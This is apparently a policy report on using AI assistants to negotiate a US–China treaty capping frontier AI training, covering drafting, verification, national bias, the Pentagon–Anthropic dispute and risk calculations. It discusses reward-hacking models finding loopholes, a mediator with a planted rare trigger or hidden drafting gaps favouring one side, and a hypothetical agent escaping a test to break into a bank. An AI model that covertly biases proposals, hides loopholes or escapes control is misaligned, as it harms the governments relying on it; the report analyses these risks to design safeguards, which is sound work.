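Models have also been unreliable about existing law. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, asked 21 models to supply American case citations from memory, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. A search tool would help, but may not be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took a Polish legal exam with access to many precedents. They did very well on style, but scored zero for their use of legal provisions and sometimes cited statutes that do not exist. An assistant drafting a treaty should therefore link every precedent to its source so that a lawyer can check it. *The Death of the Legal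 Author* (2026) also judges current models better at working with private legal documents than at drafting law.

AI looks more promising for finding loopholes in a draft. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real sets of rules as simulations, leaving out the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. They then trained a model to score as highly as possible under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered 61% of them. Sampling many answers from the same model without the extra training found 54%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on that training. The loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the model may have read about some of them before. A new treaty would have no such record, so a model might find a smaller share of its loopholes.

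Fixing the loopholes was harder, because patches written by AI often closed only the obvious version of a loophole, and each new patch led the search to subtler ones. The redrafted training clause would also need to be searched and patched, starting with the gap it leaves for models that learn from other models' text. Each government should also expect the other to search for loopholes in private. A shared search before signing would leave fewer surprises, though a government that found a useful loophole might not disclose it.

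A more rigorous method is to translate the rules into formal logic and have a computer simulate what people could do under them. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) showed that this can work for tax law, but the language models of the time could not do the translation well enough. A cap on training compute consists mostly of definitions and sums, so it should be easier to translate than a tax code.

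An agreement between the United States and China would probably have English and Chinese versions with equal legal force, and the error rates for contracts don't show whether the two versions would match. Negotiators could test this by giving each version to a separate group of lawyers or AI systems, along with the same 50 hypothetical cases. If the English readers counted four linked training runs as one and the Chinese readers counted them as four, the translators would know which definition to fix.

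An assistant could most plausibly save experts' time by checking drafts for consistency. Article V of the draft agreement gives governments 120 days to find and register every covered set of chips, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. A government that followed the appendix would be in breach by the fifth month. The commentary also refers to the monitoring body by another organisation's name in two places. Scher and colleagues used language models for some of the research and drafting, but people wrote the vast majority of the text and reviewed all of it. The reviewers still missed these errors, and an assistant could check for them after every change to the text.

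### Clear, measurable and acceptable

A clause can be clear and still be impossible to check. The draft sets a duty to declare more than 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites cannot see a set of chips that small. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, 625 times the draft's limit. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, yet by the draft's own figures it could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. The satellite estimate comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Tracking chips from the factory would help with new chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million existing ones may be unaccounted for.

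A verifiable clause can still measure the wrong thing. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute, which inspectors can count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses compute as a substitute, for a similar reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that this works only if advanced models need large, monitored groups of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. If either condition fails, every party could obey the treaty and the danger would remain.

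Whether states will accept a clause is a separate matter again.

| Clause in the draft | Clear? | Measurable? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Only once "run" has a definition that covers linked runs | Mostly, at declared sites with inspectors present | Depends on the level of the cap |
| Declare every set of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Yes | Not from outside, for small sites | Hard, because it covers military and intelligence sites |
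| No research that would "significantly increase" capabilities | No | Barely | Depends on where the line falls |
| Challenge inspections by consensus | Yes | Yes | Probably, since each side has a veto |

The last clause does best on the three qualities in the table, so an assistant that scored clauses on those alone would favour it, even though it would do the least to catch cheating.

Better wording helps least with the research ban. An assistant could replace "significantly increase" with a number by banning any method that cuts the compute needed for a given test score by more than 10%. That would be clearer, but somebody would have to run the forbidden experiment to find out whether a new method exceeds the threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how to check this part of the draft but leaves open where the banned category should begin. A list of permitted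 methods is easier to check, and the draft already requires one for training runs above 10²² operations.

Other clauses depend on technology that still has to be developed. Inspectors could monitor chips remotely if the chips had a reliable way to report their activity, but Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to withstand tampering by a capable state will take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors cannot determine. This rule would let governments sign before the technology was ready. It could also shut down ordinary commercial services, and only the governments can decide whether to accept that.

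The level of the cap is a political choice too. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four specify a cap on training compute: one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, even though all four proposals would set strict international limits. An assistant could work out which existing models each cap would have stopped and how long a hidden site of a given size would take to reach it, but not how much risk a government should accept in return for better AI.

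The hardest choice is how much physical access to give foreign inspectors at military data centres. The draft allows less access at sensitive sites because no government would accept the deal otherwise, but a government would be most likely to hide a banned training run at those same sites.

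## Whether rival governments could trust the same assistant

An assistant needs information about what each government wants in order to find trades between them, and whoever controls the assistant could steer the result. The governments would therefore have to agree on whose system to use, where to run it and what information to give it. They could share one assistant as a mediator, each use their own, or each use their own and have people compare the two sets of proposals.

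### Three arrangements

| | One shared mediator | A separate assistant for each side | Two assistants, with people comparing their proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the secrets? | The mediator, and anyone who gains control of its computers | Each government's own assistant, and its supplier if the supplier runs it | The same, but each side also sees the other's finished packages |
| Who can alter the system? | Its developer and its operator | Each government and its supplier | Each government and its supplier |
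| What happens if it errs? | Both governments receive the same mistake | One government acts on the mistake, and the other may exploit it | People may notice where the proposals differ, but not a mistake that both assistants make |

A shared mediator has the best chance of finding a good trade because it sees both governments' score sheets. It also carries the greatest risk, since a single break-in would expose the worst terms each government would accept. Forethought would train its mediator to reach "fair and desired outcomes", so whoever trains it must decide what is fair. Splitting the gains equally and splitting them in proportion to each country's computing power are both defensible, but they favour different countries.

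Separate assistants let each government keep its secrets to itself, but each assistant has to infer the other side's priorities. In the five-issue experiments described earlier, language models identified the other side's top priority only 51% of the time.

Comparing proposals partly makes up for this. Suppose each assistant produces five packages, the negotiators exchange them, and each government privately scores all ten on its own score sheet. If each assistant has an independent 51% chance of reading the other side's top priority correctly, there is a 76% chance that at least one does, and one correct reading may be enough to produce a package with the right trade. Each government then tells the other which of the ten it could accept. Those answers reveal something about each government's limits, but much less than its score sheet would.

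However, the assistants' mistakes may not be independent. If each overlooks a drafting flaw 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will overlook it 1% of the time. If half of those oversights come from something both learned from the same texts, both will overlook it about 5% of the time.

### National bias in language models

Researchers have found that a model's advice can depend on which country is asking. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 foreign policy dilemmas. The study was by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the data company Scale AI. Experts wrote each dilemma with blanks for the countries' names, and filling these in produced 66,473 questions. In one dilemma, a state that rejects an old border treaty must either accept the border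 or send troops into the disputed area.

When the models had two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none of the seven models did so for China, Russia or India. All seven recommended cooperation with international agreements to each of the five countries more than 75% of the time, though generally less often to China, Russia and India. The countries did not all face the same dilemmas, but the results were mostly similar when Jensen and colleagues kept only the dilemmas common to all five.

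A model's country of origin did not predict its advice well. Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama, from the American company Meta, both recommended force more readily to the United States than to China. In the benchmark of nuclear decisions described earlier, models from the same country also disagreed about whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement. Two governments that each used a domestic model could not assume that the models' biases would cancel out.

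The CSIS study is a weak guide to current models, and it tested models only in English. The dilemmas also had no correct answers, so different advice for China and the United States is not necessarily wrong. But even a small bias could matter in a mediator. Suppose two states are dividing 100 points and each needs at least 40. A mediator that splits the surplus equally would propose 50 each. If it mistakenly set the first state's minimum at 50, it would propose 55 and 45. Both states would still prefer this to no agreement, so they might sign without noticing the bias.

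Governments could test for this by swapping the countries' names while leaving everything else in the dispute unchanged. If the extra five points moved with the name "United States", the mediator would be biased. The test would be easy to run in both English and Chinese. Negotiators should also count refusals, which may reflect a company's policy, because a mediator that declined to help one side with some of its demands would not be neutral, even if it had a good reason. On the CSIS escalation questions with two options, the highest refusal rate was just over 4%, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was advising Russia.

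### When the maker would be bound by the treaty

A treaty on frontier AI would restrict the companies best able to build a powerful assistant. A company planning a training run of 10²⁶ operations, for example, could go ahead under the highest cap proposed so far but not under the lowest.

An AI company's assistant could favour the company without making a false statement. It could describe the costs of a low cap in detail and the benefits briefly, propose five packages that all contain a high cap, or define a training run in a way that leaves a loophole the company could use. Nobody at the company would need to intend this, because a model trained partly on the company's documents might reflect the company's views. Comparing an American assistant with a Chinese one might not reveal the bias, since AI companies in both countries could prefer loose limits.

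Anthropic campaigns for AI safety and supports more regulation of AI, so officials who oppose strict limits might also suspect its assistant of favouring such limits.

A university or research institute could build the assistant instead, as MIT built the seabed model and made most of its own cost estimates. The assistant could probably use a fairly small model, since an ordinary program can score every package when there are only a few thousand. The governments could also require the assistant to return the best package it can find at each of several fixed caps, so that people would choose the cap.

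### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can deeply distrust even an AI supplier from its own country, as a recent American court case shows. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

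The federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

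Anthropic says it has no backdoor or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said the Pentagon's concern remained even without a kill switch, because the model is unpredictable (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

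Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry group, supported Anthropic in the case.

A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) had struck down the parallel designation under the other law, which defines the risk more narrowly. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The company had given unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new model before approving it, and the government did not explain in the record why this testing would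 miss a hidden bias. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as its only objection specific to Anthropic.

Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to. The appeals court gave the Pentagon extra deference because the case involved national security. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree.

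The case is still a warning for anyone who hopes two rival governments will share a mediator. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, yet it still treated the company's influence over its own models as a security risk. Chinese officials would have far more reason to worry about an American mediator. If the California judge is right about the government's motive, a government that wanted to leave the talks could also claim to distrust the mediator, and nobody could prove otherwise.

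The majority's reasoning also suggests a partial solution. A military needs new versions of a model to keep up with its rivals, but negotiators could use one frozen version throughout the talks. The supplier could not change that version later, though any bias it already had would remain.

### What each safeguard can prove

| Safeguard | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
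| Open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters | Both governments have the same model, and each can run it on its own computers | How the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried |
| Code that both sides have inspected | The written rules for scoring and choosing packages are the agreed ones | Whether this code is what actually runs |
| Secure hardware | The agreed program ran and its operator could not read the data, provided the hardware withstands attack | Whether the agreed program is neutral |
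| Audits by both rivals | The system passed the tests that each side's experts devised | Whether it has flaws that the experts missed or kept to themselves |
| Use only on non-secret material | The system can't leak secrets, because it never receives any | Whether a better deal exists that depends on hidden limits |

A government can have a model's weights without understanding them. Suppose a model favours one country only in response to a rare kind of input, which makes up one in 100,000 of those testers might try. Testers who try 10,000 inputs at random have about a 90% chance of missing it. They would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it, and someone who planted such a trigger deliberately would make it much rarer.

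Inspecting the code is more useful if the system has two parts. A language model could suggest packages and draft text, while a short program that both sides can read scores the packages and decides which to return. A biased model could still leave out a good package, but it could not change the score of a package on the list. Negotiators could also add their own packages.

Secure hardware would prevent a shared mediator's operator from seeing confidential information. Forethought hopes that the parties could eventually verify that the hardware runs the right algorithms, doesn't retain data and has no hidden channel for sending it out. But the secure chips mentioned earlier come from Nvidia, an American company, and China might suspect a hidden weakness in them just as the Pentagon suspected one in Claude. Forethought says that present technology can provide neither fully verifiable neutrality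 nor the security that high-stakes negotiations need.

Audits by rival governments have an advantage over inspection by a neutral party, because each side has a strong motive to look for anything that favours the other, though much less reason to report a flaw that favours itself. Each government should therefore choose some of its tests in secret and run them on the final version of the model, so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them.

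The one safeguard that governments could adopt straight away is to give the assistant only non-secret material. It could still do much of the drafting and checking described in the previous section, or suggest packages based on published positions. It could not work with private information, which is where a mediator is most valuable. Even with this safeguard, each ministry should run the assistant on its own computers, because a supplier that could read the ministry's questions would learn which concessions it was considering.

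### Judging a proposal on its terms

A government can accept a shared assistant's proposal without trusting the assistant. Its own analysts can score the proposal, its lawyers can look for loopholes and its engineers can check whether inspectors could enforce the terms. If the proposal is better than no agreement, the government can sign it even if a rival's assistant wrote it. Distrust therefore need not rule out a shared assistant when the assistant has received no secrets and people can check the terms themselves.

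It is less convincing when several packages are acceptable. In the earlier example, a state that needs 40 points can see that 45 is enough, but it can't tell that an unbiased mediator would have offered it 50. To find that out, it would need to know the other side's limit, which the mediator is supposed to keep secret.

A long treaty is also hard to judge by reading it. The training clause discussed earlier left a gap for linked runs that its drafters did not intend. A system designed to hide a gap could probably hide it better, and the government that knew about the gap would have an advantage from the day the treaty took effect. A second assistant from an unrelated developer might catch the gap.

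Judging the terms also doesn't protect secrets, because a government that has told a mediator the least it would accept can't take that information back by rejecting the proposal.

The reply does not work at all when a mediator reports that no agreement is possible, because there are no terms to judge. If the mediator has overestimated the minimum one side would accept, the governments may end talks that could have succeeded. With two assistants, one could still propose a package that the other had missed. Governments that share a mediator should therefore have their own people and systems search again when it reports that no deal is possible.

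## Whether the United States and China have terms both would accept

An AI assistant can find a deal only if there are terms that both the United States and China would accept. Neither country has said what it would need before accepting a limit on frontier AI, and both would have reasons to mislead anyone who asked. The evidence of their terms is what their officials have agreed to, said in public and kept off the agenda.

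### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and little came of them. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. An AI assistant that compared the two agendas beforehand could have warned both sides that they planned to discuss different things.

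In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was probably easy to make, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, but *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals and no change in the strategic competition. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) noted that the White House had issued a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale"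 campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Beijing accepted within a week, and after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

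The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Two accounts of each meeting

The governments describe these agreements differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September statements. For Shenzhen, the main Chinese source is *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, and the American account comes from remarks by Bessent and Trump.

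| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention |
| Safety rules (Shenzhen) | The leaders agreed to draw them up jointly | Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks |

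The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's statement the next day still said "AI". The difference is harmless in a press release but could be serious in a treaty, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses "superintelligence" for systems far smarter than people. One government could then read a limit on superintelligence as covering every chatbot, while the other read it as covering nothing that exists yet. An AI assistant that compared the English and Chinese texts should catch the mismatch.

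The Shenzhen accounts differ on substance. Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, which is close to what Bessent described, but he didn't mention armed forces. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report doesn't mention military AI either, though it says Trump called for closer cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. China may think Xi's general statement covers military AI, or it may have agreed in private without wanting a public commitment. Alternatively, Bessent may have described a shared sentiment as an agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

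Trump's remark about joint safety rules, which the Russian state agency Sputnik reported on 21 November, would matter more if it described a real plan. In September he had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Xi, standing next to Trump a few hours later, said that AI's development must always be under human control.

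### Why none of this limits AI

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures. These measures would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two countries, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

Such measures can still be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the American government had ordered an attack. A prompt and believable warning from Washington could prevent retaliation that neither side wanted.

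The Shenzhen understanding sounds more like a limit, because it restricts what armed forces can do. But Bessent described it in three different ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement in every targeting decision, while under the last, a general could approve an operation and then let software choose the targets.

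None of the three defines involvement. An officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in some sense. A rival also could not easily tell from outside whether a drone's software had waited for a person's approval. The understanding is therefore best treated as another confidence-building measure until the governments write down which decisions it covers and how to verify compliance.

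### Six issues, and what each government wants

The American positions in the table below come mostly from Bessent's statements, including one in Curi and Caputo (2026), *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. The Chinese positions come from official readouts, the foreign ministry and state television. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, collects several of these statements. The last column is inference.

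| Issue | The United States has stated | China has stated | What this may imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | China may buy nothing better than Nvidia's H200 | The controls are an attempt to hold China back | China wants relief, but perhaps not more H200s |
| Open models | Talks should cover both open and closed models | AI should be open, and also secure and controllable | A ban on open models is out of reach, but shared tests may not be |
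| Misuse by third parties | Powerful models must not reach dangerous groups | The two countries should jointly prevent misuse | The interests largely coincide |
| Military AI | Humans must be involved in major operations | AI must stay under human control | Agreement on a principle, but probably not on checks |
| Inspection | No offer to admit Chinese inspectors | American companies should face outside audits | Each would rather inspect than be inspected |
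| A slower frontier | A pause is impossible because China would not pause | Calls to slow down are "fear-mongering" | Neither wants to be the one that asks |

Misuse of AI by third parties is the easiest subject to agree on, because neither government gains when a criminal gang uses AI to attack a bank. Before the September talks, the United States suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves and share information about AI-directed cyberattacks. But even on this issue, the United States partly blames China. Bessent has since said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the American lead is the best defence.

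Open-weight models are harder to bargain over because they are central to China's strategy for spreading its AI abroad and companies cannot recall them after release. In his July speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body, Xi praised openness but also called for AI to be "secure and controllable". Some experts read this as a sign that Beijing might restrict open models if security problems arose. The United States exempted Chinese open models from its secret framework for testing frontier AI after American technology companies objected to restrictions. If a rule required every developer to test both open and closed models for dangerous abilities before release, both countries would have to make concessions.

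The public record is thinnest on inspection. The state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that the United States should first submit its own companies to third-party audits, and it singled out Anthropic. It also suggested joint testing and possible regulation of abilities "that could genuinely cause serious harm". Many observers took the post as a statement of China's conditions for the September talks. Joint testing would be a start, but neither government has said it would let the other's inspectors into a data centre, and both have reasons to refuse, which are described in the section on commitment.

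The differences in priorities in the table might allow trades across issues. The most discussed trade would exchange chips for safety.

### Chips for safety

Under this deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips, and China would commit to stronger AI safety measures. The deal resembles the earlier example in which each party concedes on the issue it cares about less. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September, and American officials want China to take extreme risks seriously.

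Singer thinks the United States should reject the trade in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also thinks a grand bargain to broadly relax the competition is neither realistic nor desirable. His commentary gives few direct reasons, but one follows from the rest of his argument. He says China has begun to invest in safety for its own sake. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has run its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder thought the results resembled his company's. If China already has reasons to manage these risks, the United States would be making concessions for something China might do anyway.

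The September talks partly support him. The United States kept chip controls out of its proposal, and China agreed to the incident channel anyway. But China gave up little by agreeing to a telephone line, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what it would want in return for a cap on training.

A stronger objection is that the deal would be hard to enforce. Once the United States had delivered the chips, China could quickly abandon the promises it made in return and still keep the chips for years. The chips would also make China a stronger competitor if the deal collapsed, so the trade could create the kind of commitment problem Fearon describes.

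The case for the trade is strongest if the United States, instead of selling chips, lets Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres outside China. The licence would lapse unless China kept its side of the deal. The operator could record how customers used the chips and cut off access within minutes of a breach. China would get useful computing power straight away, and the United States would keep its leverage. If the two sides preferred sales, they could split them into ten equal deliveries, each conditional on the last round of checks. If China broke the deal after three deliveries, it would keep only 30% of the chips.

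American policy is moving the other way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China might also refuse, since renting would leave its companies dependent on a rival that could cut off their access and look through their records.

It is also unclear how much China would concede for access to chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while they tried to build their own supply of chips, which he thought were many years behind. He has an interest in making the controls look both effective and harmless. But if he is right about the orders, offering to let China buy more H200s would give the United States little leverage, and China may instead want better chips or the machines that make them. An assistant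 that scored "chip access" as a single item would miss this difference, so it should ask Chinese officials to rate each kind of access separately.

The trade is therefore worth exploring only if the United States can check the safety commitments and withhold the chips. The public record contains no offer of such commitments from China or of such chips from the United States.

### Pacing the frontier

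The Center for American Progress wrote its proposal before the September talks. It wanted the governments to begin discussing how to "pace the frontier", meaning to moderate the speed of the most advanced AI development. The phrase comes from an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The letter does not define a mechanism, and the Center does not propose a cap either. It suggests five things that the talks could produce:

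- a "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint commitment to publish research on aligning and controlling AI
- a statement by both presidents about the risk of losing control

The governments have adopted the first of these, at least on paper. They also set a date for another exchange, on AI's risks and benefits in general rather than on pacing. Their accounts of the talks since then mention neither a shared definition nor a commitment to publish research. In September, the two sides issued separate statements instead of a joint one.

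The Center argues that cooperation requires shared interests, not trust. It suspects that the Chinese Communist Party fears an uncontrolled American model more than a Chinese one, because the party believes it controls its own laboratories. A rogue system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule. If the Center is right, China would gain from anything that slowed American laboratories. This is a guess about private motives, but it relies on the party's concern for its own survival, for which there is plenty of evidence.

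Officials on both sides have publicly rejected a slowdown. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The following week China's foreign ministry pushed back against the American companies' calls to slow down. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent promised exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

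Some Chinese sources sound more worried than the foreign ministry. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's status makes the essay hard to dismiss as one academic's opinion. But the essay does not offer terms, and a government that fears a technology can still believe it must master it first.

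The two governments might both fear losing control of AI but mean different things by it. The Center cites the researcher Zilan Qian's observation that Chinese sources define "loss of control" in several ways. CCTV's distinction between security threats and technological competition is a sensible place to begin, but each government would be tempted to classify its own projects as competition and its rival's as threats. An AI assistant could help by asking both sides about 50 hypothetical systems and recording which ones each considers a threat. The two sides could then start from the cases on which they agree.

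Talks about pacing also carry a risk for the side with more to hide. Former American officials told Chow of the South China Morning Post that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read those remarks, which may make them warier of such talks.

### How much risk would make a limit attractive

A simple calculation shows how a government's view of the danger could change its answer. Suppose that winning the race is worth +1 to a state, losing is worth −1, a catastrophe is worth −10 and a limit on both states is worth 0. Let *c* be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the state's chance of winning if it does not. Racing is then worth

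(1 − *c*)(2*p* − 1) − 10*c*

A state that expects to win 70% of the races that don't end in catastrophe values racing at 0.4 − 10.4*c*, so it prefers the limit once *c*, the probability of catastrophe, exceeds about 3.8%. A state that expects to win only 30% of those races prefers the limit at any level of risk, because racing is worth −0.4 to it even if catastrophe is impossible.

The figures are invented, so readers need to know how much the answer depends on them. For each state, the table gives the risk of catastrophe above which it would prefer the limit.

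| Assumption | Expects to win 70% | Expects to win 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Catastrophe is worth −100 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Catastrophe is worth −2 | 17% | 29% |
| The limit removes only half of the risk | 7.4% | 13.8% |
| There is a 20% chance that the rival secretly breaks the limit and wins | 5.8% | 9.3% |

The state that expects to win 30% of the time prefers the limit in every row. Whether a state accepts a limit depends most on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. A government that regards catastrophe as the end of everything will accept a limit even when the risk is far below 1%, while one that regards it as a very bad industrial accident may not accept one even when the risk is 15%.

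Fear of losing can make a state more willing to accept a reliable limit. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1, a state with a 70% chance of winning prefers such a limit however small the risk from racing, because the race's expected payoff is negative. But if it also sees a 20% chance that its rival will cheat and win, it will sign only if that risk is above about 4%.

The calculation also shows that uneven terms could make a deal possible where an even limit would fail. Suppose the United States puts its chance of winning at 70%, China thinks the odds are even, and both put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. Racing is then worth about +0.09 to the United States and −0.30 to China. The United States would refuse an even limit worth 0, but would accept one that preserved part of its lead and was worth +0.1. China would get −0.1, which it would still prefer to the race. With terms tilted toward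 the United States, a deal becomes possible once both sides put the risk at about 2%, rather than 3.8%. In practice, the tilt might mean letting each side keep the models and chips it already has. An assistant could help by proposing such terms, since neither government is likely to propose the other's share.

Tilting the terms toward one side does not help if both governments expect to win 70% of the time. Both forecasts cannot be right, but each government will demand a deal that reflects its own, and no division satisfies both unless the risk is at least 3.8%.

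Chip sales would also change the odds. If they reduced the American chance of winning from 70% to 55%, the United States would prefer an even limit at any risk above about 1%. Parity makes a limit easier to accept, but the United States is trying to avoid it because a failed deal would leave the country with a smaller lead and no limit.

The model does not fit China's behaviour very well. If China thinks it is behind, as Bessent's comments about its chips suggest, it should be asking for a limit, but its foreign ministry has done the opposite. One explanation is that China expects to catch up. Another is that it expects a limit to keep it in second place, as Stalin may have feared the Baruch Plan would. If China thought such a limit was half as bad as losing, and its chance of winning was 30%, the risk of catastrophe would have to be just over 1% for it to accept. A third is that its leaders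 privately want a limit but see no advantage in asking for one while the American president says he doesn't want it. Each explanation calls for different terms, and the public record does not show which is right.

### Terms for narrow measures

The two governments have already reached agreements on narrow measures, so a zone of possible agreement exists for these. They have a channel for incidents, plans to exchange methods of testing models and, by the American account, an understanding about military decisions. China's commerce ministry publicly confirmed the first dialogue, and Beijing later called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported.

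There are probably other terms both countries would accept. At the United Nations in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with commitments that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Singer recommends that the two countries compare how they organise teams that try to make models misbehave, but withhold any specialised biology and the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. These measures require little of either government and address dangers that benefit neither.

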